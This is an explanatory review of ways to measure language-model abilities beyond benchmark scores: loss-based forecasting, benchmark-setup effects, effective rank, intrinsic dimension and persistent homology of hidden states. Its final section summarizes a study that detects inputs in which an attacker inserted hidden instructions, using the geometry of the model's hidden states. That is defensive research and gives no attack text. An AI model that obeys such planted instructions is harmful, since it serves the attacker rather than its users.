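Their score, rBridge, is a small model's loss on reasoning that a much stronger model wrote for each benchmark problem. The researchers weight the loss on each token by the probability the stronger model gave that token when writing it. This makes the tokens that matter to the answer count for more, because the stronger model tends to give them higher probability. For example, in a solution that adds up digits and takes the remainder after division by 9, the words for that step matter, but line breaks and numbering don't. The two models may divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers calculate the weights letter by letter and average them within each token.

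The written reasoning is useful partly because it resembles the text the small model was trained on. Across five benchmarks, the small model's average loss was 75% lower on the reasoning than on the answers that came with the benchmarks.

In the first of three tests of rBridge, Koh and colleagues used models with 4 to 98 million parameters to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce better models at 1.2 billion parameters. rBridge put 80.8% of the pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Five other scores, including accuracy and the probability of the correct answer, needed 100 to 733 times as much computation to do equally well. At the smallest scale, ranking the datasets by accuracy was no better than guessing.

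The second test compared a model with 1 billion parameters to models with 13 and 32 billion as all of them trained on more text. The small model's rBridge score accounted for 83% to 87% of the variation in the large models' results on six benchmarks, and it predicted results left out of the fit with an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. Accuracy was a worse predictor, even when measured on models 7 to 13 times larger than the one used for rBridge.

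The third test used the relationship from one training dataset to predict a 7-billion-parameter model's results on another. The predictions had little error, but the test covered only one new dataset because training the extra models was so expensive.

The dataset ranking is the strongest of these results because it requires the score to distinguish between models that had different training. The correlations in the second test are weaker evidence, since nearly everything changes as a model trains.

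A geometric measure such as effective rank might improve a forecast based on average loss only because average loss covers so much text that is irrelevant to the task. To show that geometry adds information, researchers would have to compare it with loss on relevant text.

Simple output scores can disagree, so a comparison with geometry needs more than one. Suppose the probability of the correct answer to a two-option question rises from 0.01 to 0.02, while that of the wrong answer rises from 0.02 to 0.04. The correct answer's probability has doubled, but its share of the two options' combined probability is still one third. The model may have learned only the format of the question.

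### When a different test reveals more

Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is run, and for the strongest current models this can matter more than anything a finer score would show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games where a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in another.

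The setups differ in what the model can remember, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains for the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. On its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard setup and 98.0% with the other. Its best score with the standard setup was 62.7%, on the highest reasoning setting.

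OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the two memory features raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model whose official score was 7.8%. ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes both kinds of score, one to compare models under equal conditions and the other to show how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it.

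The higher score is more relevant to the question of hidden ability. The second setup gives the model only its own earlier reasoning, so the ability to solve the games must come from the model. This is less clear for Schema, a system built around existing models that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13% to 95% on the public games without any change to its weights, but part of that gain may come from the method Schema supplies. The researchers also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

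A single overall score can also hide differences between models, just as an average loss hides differences between tokens. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. When the index is split by subject, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

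Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks may not predict how well a model does such work. For instance, benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. In its October results, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

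GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 work tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as bad at software engineering, so which model is better depends on the kind of work. Before using internal geometry to explain a difference between two models, a researcher would have to decide which ranking the geometry should match.

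Asking each question several times can also reveal differences. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try. One always fails on the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question. If each model answers every question five times, the first answers 97% of the questions correctly all five times, but the second does so for only about 86%. Repeated sampling is therefore enough to distinguish a model that lacks particular skills or facts from one that can answer every question but is unreliable.

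## Measuring the spread and dimension of representations

Geometric studies of language models rely mainly on effective rank (RankMe), spectral decay (α-ReQ) and intrinsic dimension. RankMe and α-ReQ measure how evenly a cloud of hidden states spreads over its directions, while intrinsic dimension estimates how many coordinates are needed to locate a point within it. Papers compute these measures in different ways, and the differences can change a conclusion.

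### From texts to a spectrum

RankMe and α-ReQ start from the same five steps.

1. Choose a set of texts. Li and colleagues used 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long.
2. Choose a layer and a token position. Many studies take the last token, because only its hidden state can draw on the whole text.
3. Run the model on every text and store the hidden states in a table, with one row per text and one column per coordinate.
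4. Centre the table by subtracting the average hidden state from every row.
5. Find the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The variances along these principal directions are the eigenvalues of the table's covariance matrix. Listed from largest to smallest (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on), they form the spectrum.

A narrow set of texts makes any model look low-dimensional. After centring, 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, however many coordinates the model has. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 directions held 40% to 90% of the variance in six models with about 5,000 coordinates. It used 200 short prompts built from simple tasks such as naming antonyms and capital cities, so some of that concentration may come from the prompts.

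### Effective rank

RankMe turns the spectrum into a number of directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share of the variance, pᵢ, and then:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

RankMe equals k when k directions have equal variance and the others have none, and it is lower than k when the k shares are unequal. For example, if four directions hold 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the variance, the entropy is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940, and RankMe is exp(0.940) = 2.56.

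Li and colleagues use this version, but *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measure with singular values instead of eigenvalues. For a centred table, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so they are more even. In the example, the shares become 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, and the measure rises to 3.58.

The two versions can rank models in opposite orders. A cloud with three equal directions has a RankMe of 3 under both formulas, which is higher than the four-direction cloud's RankMe if we use eigenvalues and lower if we use singular values.

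### Spectral decay

α-ReQ measures how steeply the spectrum falls. It assumes that the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law:

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A higher α therefore means the variance is more concentrated, and usually goes with a lower RankMe. To estimate α, researchers plot the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank, fit a straight line and reverse the sign of the slope.

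Real spectra are not perfectly straight on such a plot, so α depends on which ranks the line is fitted to. If a spectrum falls as 1/i up to rank 100 and as 1/i² after that, α is 1 on the first stretch and 2 on the second. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) fits the line from the tenth eigenvalue to the one 90% of the way down the spectrum. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) fits it only between ranks 100 and 200 for its 12-layer models and between ranks 400 and 800 for its 48-layer models. *Spectral Lens* also includes every token position instead of only the last.

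With this method, Liu, Paquette and Sous found that models trained with different batch sizes had different spectra at the same loss. Changing the batch size altered the spectrum much more than changing the random seed did. This is good evidence for the difference claim, but it concerns how the models were trained and doesn't show whether they differed in ability.

### Intrinsic dimension

The crumpled sheet of paper mentioned earlier could have an effective rank close to 3, but its intrinsic dimension is 2. Estimating intrinsic dimension therefore requires looking at small neighbourhoods, where a curved shape is nearly flat.

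*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) presents the TwoNN estimator, which needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. In d dimensions, the volume within a distance r of a point grows as r^d. When d is large, a slightly bigger radius takes in much more space, so the second neighbour tends to be barely further away than the first. If the points are evenly spread at this small scale, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m with probability m^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

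Turning this around gives the dimension:

d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) / ln μ

F(μ) is the share of points whose ratio is no larger than μ. Facco and colleagues calculate both logarithms for every point, discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios and fit a line through the origin to the rest. The slope of the line is their estimate of d. The estimate was 13.91 for 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

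Noise makes the estimated dimension depend on scale. When Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to a flat plane, the estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points. It rose with more points because the nearest neighbours were so close that the noise mattered. Researchers therefore repeat the estimate at several scales and look for a range where it stays constant. Other estimators use more neighbours. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies one of these to hidden states. This estimator divides the distance to the 20th neighbour by the distance to each closer one, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the inverse of the average.

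### Changing the spread without changing the outputs

Suppose a model's final hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 and dividing the matching unembedding weights by 10 leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged, as in the earlier example with three hidden states. But it raises the first coordinate's share of the variance from 50% to about 99%. RankMe therefore falls from 2 to 1.06 when computed from eigenvalues, and from 2 to 1.36 when computed from singular values.

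A similar change can alter α. If the spectrum starts with α = 1, dividing the i-th principal coordinate by the fourth root of i divides its variance by the square root of i and raises α to 1.5. The true intrinsic dimension stays the same, because an invertible linear map can't remove a coordinate. The estimated dimension can still fall if the sample is small, since a long, thin sheet looks like a line until the points are dense enough to show its width.

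Effective rank can therefore fall sharply during training without any change in the model's predictions. In practice, predictions also change during training, so the question is whether changes in spread coincide with changes in ability.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked RankMe and α-ReQ through the public checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They measured the last token at the last layer. The loss fell almost without interruption, but the geometry changed direction twice:

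| Phase | RankMe | α-ReQ | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | Rises | The learning rate was still increasing, and generated text was repetitive |
| Entropy-seeking | Grows two- to threefold | Falls | The models came to match the statistics of short phrases |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | Rises | Accuracy on factual questions rose sharply |

At step 1,000, for example, OLMo-2-7B continued a sentence about a map on a wooden table by repeatedly calling the table "large". By step 920,000, it produced coherent stories. The sequence can continue after three phases, as OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

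The pattern held when the researchers varied the number of texts, their length, the dataset and the layer. Song and colleagues used a related measure of how many directions the hidden states vary along, and also found an early fall, a recovery and a late fall in Pythia-1.4B. Evidence from a different kind of measure is more mixed. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) estimates how much information representations carry about a model's inputs and outputs. It found that a 7-billion-parameter model went through expansion and then compression, but a 1-billion-parameter model behaved quite differently. Li and colleagues, though, report their phases even in models with well under 1 billion parameters.

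### Memorised phrases and factual questions

To connect the phases to behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA's factual questions, it matched five or fewer tokens 89% of the time, so it mainly reflects short phrases. The rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models gave to the answers rose during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near the end of it and then levelled off or fell slightly.

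Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, rose through both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for longer and then rose steeply, mostly during the compression-seeking phase. Li and colleagues suggest that expansion helps a model learn short phrases, while compression goes with using information from further back in the text.

However, TriviaQA questions differ from SciQ questions in other ways. The model has to produce the answer instead of choosing from a list, and many of the facts are rare, so the model may need more training to learn them. The researchers plotted accuracy, which can make steady progress look sudden. Tracking the probability of the correct answers would show whether TriviaQA performance had begun to improve during the expansion.

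In the six models tested, the correlation across checkpoints between SciQ accuracy and RankMe ranged from −0.62 to −0.89, and the correlation between SciQ accuracy and α-ReQ ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. These high correlations are hard to interpret. SciQ accuracy rose while RankMe was growing and kept rising while RankMe shrank, so the relationship was positive in one phase and negative in the next. The sign of the overall correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Training time also affects both SciQ accuracy and RankMe, as it does in any single run.

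Garrido and colleagues found the opposite correlation in vision models. Across 110 models, a higher effective rank generally went with better performance among those trained with the same method. They treat a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and warn against using it to compare different methods. Arputharaj and colleagues later tested several measures on 260 vision models. Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable guide to accuracy, but the reliability of every measure depended on the architecture and the training objective. A researcher therefore can't assume that either a rise or a fall in effective rank means a better model.

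### How the phases could arise

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a toy model that does not involve language. The model multiplies each input by a matrix to get its features, multiplies the features by a second matrix to get the logits, and learns by gradient descent on the same kind of loss as a language model. The phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others, as some tokens are, and the model had fewer feature dimensions than classes.

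The model first separates the most common classes, and its features line up with a few directions. The features then expand as its predictions for those classes become more confident, which raises RankMe. Finally, the model starts to separate the rare classes. It has no spare dimensions for them, so it reuses existing directions. The strongest direction grows fastest, and RankMe falls. Li and colleagues did not find this compression when they made the classes equally common, gave the model enough dimensions or trained it on squared error.

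They also proved that each singular value of the features changes at a rate proportional to its current size. This alone wouldn't cause compression. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by 10%, they become 2.2 and 1.1, and their shares stay the same. Compression requires the larger one to grow by a higher percentage, which the proof allows but doesn't guarantee. The evidence that this happens comes from the simulation. The proof also assumes that learning one example never affects the output for another, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

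The toy model allows a simple explanation of the TriviaQA result. Compression may occur when a model moves on from learning common tokens to learning rare ones, and rare facts depend on rare tokens. If so, the loss on rare tokens should start to fall quickly when RankMe starts to fall, and splitting the loss by token frequency would reveal the change without any measure of geometry.

### Changes after pretraining

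After pretraining a language model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Li and colleagues measured RankMe during this process in Tülu, a model with 8 billion parameters. It rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. RankMe fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones.

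The fall coincided with a loss of variety in the model's answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than it had before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. Reinforcement learning had made good answers more likely but had apparently made some unusual ones too rare to find. Repeated sampling is enough to reveal this, so RankMe would be useful mainly as a warning that takes less compute. One series of checkpoints isn't enough to establish how reliable that warning is.

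For supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues took different checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B and trained one copy of each on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic and another on AlpacaFarm, which is closer to the final test. From earlier to later checkpoints, RankMe increased, and the share of comparisons won by the copy trained on Anthropic's data fell from 14% to 9%. They conclude that models with more pretraining are more sensitive to a mismatch between fine-tuning and test data. The amount of pretraining and RankMe rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

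### Do the phases explain abilities?

Compression can also accompany the loss of an ability. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a language model was trained further on time series (measurements taken over time). Its effective rank on ordinary text fell from about 165 to 25, and it became worse at predicting text. Someone who saw only the effective rank might have mistaken this for the useful kind of compression.

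*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found a closer link by measuring the effective rank of small networks' weights. All 29 transformers that grokked had memorised their training data within 250 steps, but they began to generalise anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. In each one, the rank dropped sharply after generalisation began, whenever that was. Among networks of a simpler type, the rank fell by 10.5% in those that grokked and by 1.1% in those that memorised random labels. The drop in rank therefore tracked generalisation rather than memorisation, but it is unlikely to have started generalisation because it came afterwards.

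Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". To test whether compression causes TriviaQA accuracy to rise, researchers would have to prevent or delay compression in a language model while keeping its data and loss the same, and then check whether accuracy still rose. Until then, the evidence supports only the claim that the phases accompany changes in ability.

### Removing the directions with the most variance

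Li and colleagues did intervene on finished models. They either removed the ten principal directions with the most variance or kept only those ten, and then measured SciQ accuracy. They repeated the test with 50 directions:

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept | Only top 10 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.318 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.327 | 0.202 |
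| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.326 | 0.199 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.308 | 0.155 |

OLMo-2-7B scored almost as well without its top ten directions, but with only those ten it scored below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Even with the top 50, it scored barely above that level.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because removing ten directions from OLMo-2-7B leaves about 4,000 others. Any ten directions might be too few to answer science questions, and the model might still answer them without almost any ten. Keeping or removing ten random directions would provide a baseline. Still, the result shows that a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance for SciQ.

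Other studies also suggest that the directions with the most variance aren't always the ones that matter most to a model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the third block of layers. Keeping only eight dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the loss to 8.1 nats (a perplexity of 3,441), compared with 10.8 nats for guessing evenly among GPT-2's tokens. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the highest-variance direction at a particular layer mainly changed the format of the response, so that the model answered directly, and removing the fourth to tenth had little effect. These results are consistent with Xu's finding that predictions depend heavily on the directions that the unembedding amplifies least.

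Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should use measures of the full spectrum, such as RankMe, instead of only the top directions. But RankMe weights each direction by its variance, so a few large directions can dominate it even though the formula includes every direction. Suppose ten directions each hold 8% of the variance, and 1,000 small ones share the remaining 20% equally. The eigenvalue version of RankMe is 41. If the number of small directions falls to 500 but they still share 20% of the variance, RankMe falls only to 36. If we keep all 1,000 small directions and remove the ten large ones, RankMe rises from 41 to 1,000. In a model like those in the table, losing the 500 small directions could destroy much of what the model uses to answer questions, while removing the ten large ones would hardly affect its accuracy.

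The singular-value version does better in this example, falling from 728 to 358 when half of the small directions disappear. Fitting α to a range that excludes the top directions also reduces their influence. Before interpreting a change in RankMe, researchers could recalculate it without the top ten directions. If the change disappears, it came from directions that SciQ accuracy barely depends on.

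### The mid-depth peak in intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension typically peaks in a model's middle layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured it in five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, using the last tokens of 20-token passages. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most layers. The main peak was usually between about layer 7 and layer 20, and most models had a smaller peak near the end. Layers at the main peak were also the first where probes for grammar and meaning did reasonably well, and the first whose hidden states transferred to tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews.

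The peak seems to depend on what the model has learned. Untrained models don't have it, and it grew during Pythia's training. It was also much lower when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in the texts. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) found the same mid-depth peak in six models, but warns that some geometric measures mostly reflect the length of the text. It also cites a study that found a higher dimension for randomised text, the reverse of Cheng and colleagues' result. The results may conflict because some studies count one hidden state per text as a point and others count one per token.

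*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduces the peak with 100-word passages. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the peak dimension was between about 19 and 22 in all six models, even though their representations had from 768 to 2,048 coordinates. This agreement may be partly an artefact, because Arputharaj and colleagues note that the two-neighbour method tends to underestimate dimensions above 20. The true dimensions could be higher and more varied.

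Measures of spread can show the opposite pattern in the same models. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy of the spectrum of the hidden states for all the tokens in a text, without centring. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, two of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers because the first token's hidden state becomes thousands of times longer than before. If one of 100 hidden states is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, its direction accounts for at least 99.99% of the sum of squares, whatever the directions of the other 99. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked the update that lengthens this state in Llama-3-8B, the entropy stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This collapse doesn't appear in studies that use only the last token,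 because they leave out the first.

Spread and dimension also diverge over training. In Pythia, intrinsic dimension grew at every layer until the end of training, while Li and colleagues found that RankMe fell during the final phase. Their "compression" therefore means that the variance became more concentrated, while the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally may have increased.

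Cheng and colleagues report that models whose peak begins at an earlier layer are better at language modelling. However, they compared only five models, which also differ in their data and architecture. Loss already measures language-modelling performance, so the correlation cannot show that the peak reveals an ability that loss misses.

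## Measuring clusters and loops with persistent homology

Persistent homology counts the clusters, loops and hollows in a cloud of points at every distance scale. It can distinguish a ring from a filled disc when both have the same effective rank, and a ring from an open curve when both have the same intrinsic dimension. Researchers have used it to compare layers, checkpoints and types of input, but no known study shows that it reveals an ability that loss does not reveal.

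### The four corners of a square

In a simple example, four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Persistent homology gradually raises a distance ε from zero and connects any two points that are at most ε apart.

1. Below ε = 1, no two points are close enough to connect, so there are four clusters.
2. At ε = 1, the four sides appear. Three of them join the clusters into one, and the fourth closes a loop.
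3. At ε = √2, or about 1.41, the diagonals appear. Any three corners are now within ε of each other, so the method fills in the triangles between them and the loop disappears.

The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale ε consists of the points, the edges between points at most ε apart, and the filled triangles whose corners are all at most ε apart. The same rule applies to groups of four or more points. Each new edge either joins two clusters or creates a loop, and each new triangle either fills a loop or closes off a hollow. A program can therefore count the clusters and loops by adding the pieces one at a time.

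The barcode has one bar for each feature, running from the scale where the feature appears to the scale where it disappears. The square has four cluster bars that start at 0. Three end at 1, when the clusters merge, and one never ends. The loop's bar runs from 1 to 1.41, so its length, or persistence, is 0.41. Researchers usually treat long bars as real structure and short ones as noise.

### What the stability theorem guarantees

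Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved in 2007 that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the barcode. If each point moves by at most δ, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2δ. The ends of the bars for a Vietoris–Rips complex then also move by at most 2δ, so only bars of length 4δ or less can appear or disappear. The loop in the square therefore survives even if every corner moves by up to 0.1.

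The theorem gives no such protection against extra points. A fifth point at the centre of the square is 0.71 from every corner, so it connects to all four before the sides appear at ε = 1. Each side then completes a triangle with the centre, so the loop never forms. A single unusual prompt could remove a loop from a cloud of hidden states in the same way. The theorem also doesn't specify which points make up a loop. *Stable Volumes for Persistent Homology* (2021) gives an example in which slight noise changes which points an algorithm picks out.

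An invertible linear map preserves the topology of a space, so a stretched ring is still a ring. But researchers have only a finite sample, and its barcode depends on the distances between the sampled points. Suppose we slide the top of the square half a unit to the right and lower it to a height of 0.87. The result is a diamond whose sides and shorter diagonal all have length 1. The diagonal appears at the same scale as the sides, so the two triangles fill in immediately and the barcode has no loop. If we had sampled many points along the outline, the barcode would still show the loop, although its bar would change length.

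As with effective rank, two models with identical outputs can therefore have different barcodes.

### Choices that change the barcode

Most studies use straight-line distance, which depends on the lengths of the hidden states as well as their directions. Four hidden states of length 1 that point north, east, south and west form a loop. If the eastern one is ten times as long, the loop never forms, because north and south connect to each other long before either connects to east. Measuring the angles between the hidden states instead would recover the loop.

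The number of points also affects the length of the bar. Four evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 give a loop that lasts from 1.41 to 2, while twelve on the same circle give one that lasts from 0.52 to 1.73, which is about twice as long.

In high dimensions, even random points produce loops. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports about 238 loops in random clouds with as many points and dimensions as its samples of hidden states, although the distribution behind the points has none. It also reports persistence entropy, which measures how evenly the total length is divided among the bars. For the cluster bars of the random clouds, the entropy was about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. A sample of 160 points has 159 cluster bars that end, and if these all had the same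 length, the entropy would be ln 159, or 5.07. The entropy of the cluster bars therefore mostly reflects the number of points.

The results depend on the choice of layer and tokens, as they do for measures of spread and dimension. When Malhotra and colleagues used the last 16 tokens of each prompt instead of only the last one, the differences between their fine-tuned models became much weaker.

Finally, most comparisons reduce the barcode to one number, and different numbers can disagree. Compare a barcode that has one loop of length 1 with another that has ten loops of length 0.1:

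| Summary | One long loop | Ten short loops |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loops | 1 | 10 |
| Longest bar | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total persistence | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence entropy | 0 | 2.30 |

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest loop in the third hidden layer of some small networks grew during training while the total persistence of all loops fell. Someone who tracked only one of these measures could have concluded that the loops were simply growing or simply shrinking.

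### Following loops from layer to layer

Ordinary persistent homology requires that edges are only ever added, as they are when ε rises within one layer. It cannot follow a loop through the model, because some edges appear and others vanish from one layer to the next. Zigzag persistence inserts an extra step between neighbouring layers that contains only the edges and triangles both layers share. A loop continues into the next layer if it survives in this shared part. Each bar then shows the range of layers over which a loop persists, instead of the range of distances ε.

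In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with twelve prompts of the form "Four months from May is", one for each month. They ran the prompts through Mistral 7B and connected each hidden state to its two nearest neighbours. At the position of the month's name, the hidden states formed a loop that lasted from layer 5 to layer 14. At the last word, where the model produces the answer, a loop lasted from layer 21 to layer 32. The example does not test whether Mistral's correct answers depend on these loops.

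Their main study used four 32-layer models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B. The prompts came from film reviews, general text, mathematics problems and code. The researchers connected the last token of each prompt to its four nearest neighbours, and they chose four because it gave the most loops.

They found tens of thousands of loops per layer, but this number means little. With 8,000 prompts, four neighbours each give at least 16,000 edges, and 7,999 are enough to join everything into one cluster. Every further edge creates a loop until a triangle fills it, so almost any cloud would have thousands. How long the loops last is more informative, and Gardinazzi and colleagues used it to distinguish four phases:

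- In the early layers, many loops form and quickly vanish as the prompts change neighbours.
- Loops that form in the middle layers tend to last longest.
- In the later layers, neighbours change relatively little.
- In the last two or three layers, many new loops form as the model prepares its output.

To see whether the phases matter for performance, the researchers removed blocks of five neighbouring layers and tested the models on WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify which noun a pronoun refers to. Removing early layers brought accuracy close to chance. Removing later layers lowered accuracy much less, unless the block reached the end of the model.

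They also used the barcodes to decide which layers to prune, or remove permanently. For each layer, they calculated the share of its loops that also existed in other layers, giving nearby layers more weight. They pruned the layers where this share was within 10% of its maximum, since little seems to change there. For comparison, they removed the same number of layers using two existing methods, which remove the layers whose output is most similar to their input. Both methods selected the same layers.

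Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the topological method scored higher on five, lower on three and the same on three. Its average advantage of 0.9 percentage points comes from one result, the pruned Mistral's MMLU score, which was 53.2% with the topological method and 38.2% with the others. Without that result, the simpler methods score 0.5 points higher on average. Pruning also lowered Llama 3's MMLU score from 65.1% to 53.4% with either approach.

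The barcodes therefore contain some information about which layers a model can do without. This isn't evidence of an ability that benchmarks miss, since the benchmarks themselves measure how much performance drops after each removal. The researchers also noticed that models with more long-lasting loops performed worse, but they compared only four models, which differ in many other ways.

### Loops during pretraining

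Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, followed loops through training in several kinds of language model. They treated the tokens of each sentence as a cloud and summarised its holes with a number they call perforation:

perforation = H₁ ln 2 + H₂ ln 3 + H₃ ln 5 + …

H₁ is the number of loops, H₂ the number of hollows, and so on. Perforation is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the logarithm of a successive prime, starting with 2. The surface of a ring doughnut has two independent loops and one hollow, so its perforation is 2 ln 2 + ln 3 ≈ 2.48. Exponentiating this sum gives 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3. Prime factorizations are unique, so the counts can always be recovered.

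Fitz and colleagues prove that a shape's perforation stays the same when the shape bends or stretches, but the number of holes found in a sample of points still depends on the distances between them, as in the diamond example. Perforation also ignores the length of the bars, so a loop with a very short bar counts as much as one with a long bar.

They first trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on English, German and Japanese. Perforation in the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens as the models improved. It stayed near zero when they trained the LSTMs on random strings of words. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia transformer, perforation instead dropped sharply early in training and then stayed below 2 in all six layers. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) likewise found that clusters merged at smaller distances as transformers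 trained, but persistent loops did not increase substantially.

Both kinds of network became better at predicting text, yet perforation rose in one and fell in the other. Perforation is therefore weak evidence of ability unless the networks being compared have the same architecture. Fitz and colleagues suggest that transformers have few holes because their layers are fully connected. To test this, they trained convolutional networks, which have sparser connections, and found a perforation of 3 to 6 in the middle layers. That fits their explanation, but the architectures also differ in other ways. Fitz and colleagues did not compare models with equal loss or test whether models with more holes were better at any task.

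### Normal and adversarial inputs

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden states of six models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on normal inputs and on inputs where an attacker had inserted hidden instructions. With adversarial inputs, clusters generally merged at larger distances, and there were fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and persisted over a wider range of distances. In the largest model, however, the number of loops rose in some layers and fell in others, and in two smaller models part of the pattern reversed at layer 32.

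A simple classifier that used summaries of the barcodes separated the two kinds of input perfectly in every model. This was easier than classifying individual inputs, because each barcode described 4,096 inputs at once. Fay and colleagues also tested standard linear classifiers on individual hidden states from Mistral 7B. The best of them was 99.5% to 100% accurate at all five layers tested, which left the topological classifier little room to do better.

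The classifier's test samples also probably shared many examples with its training samples. The researchers drew 64 samples of 4,096 hidden states for each kind of input, or about 262,000 draws per kind, from a dataset with just over 62,000 examples in total, so the samples must overlap. Malhotra and colleagues warn that treating overlapping samples as independent greatly exaggerates statistical significance.

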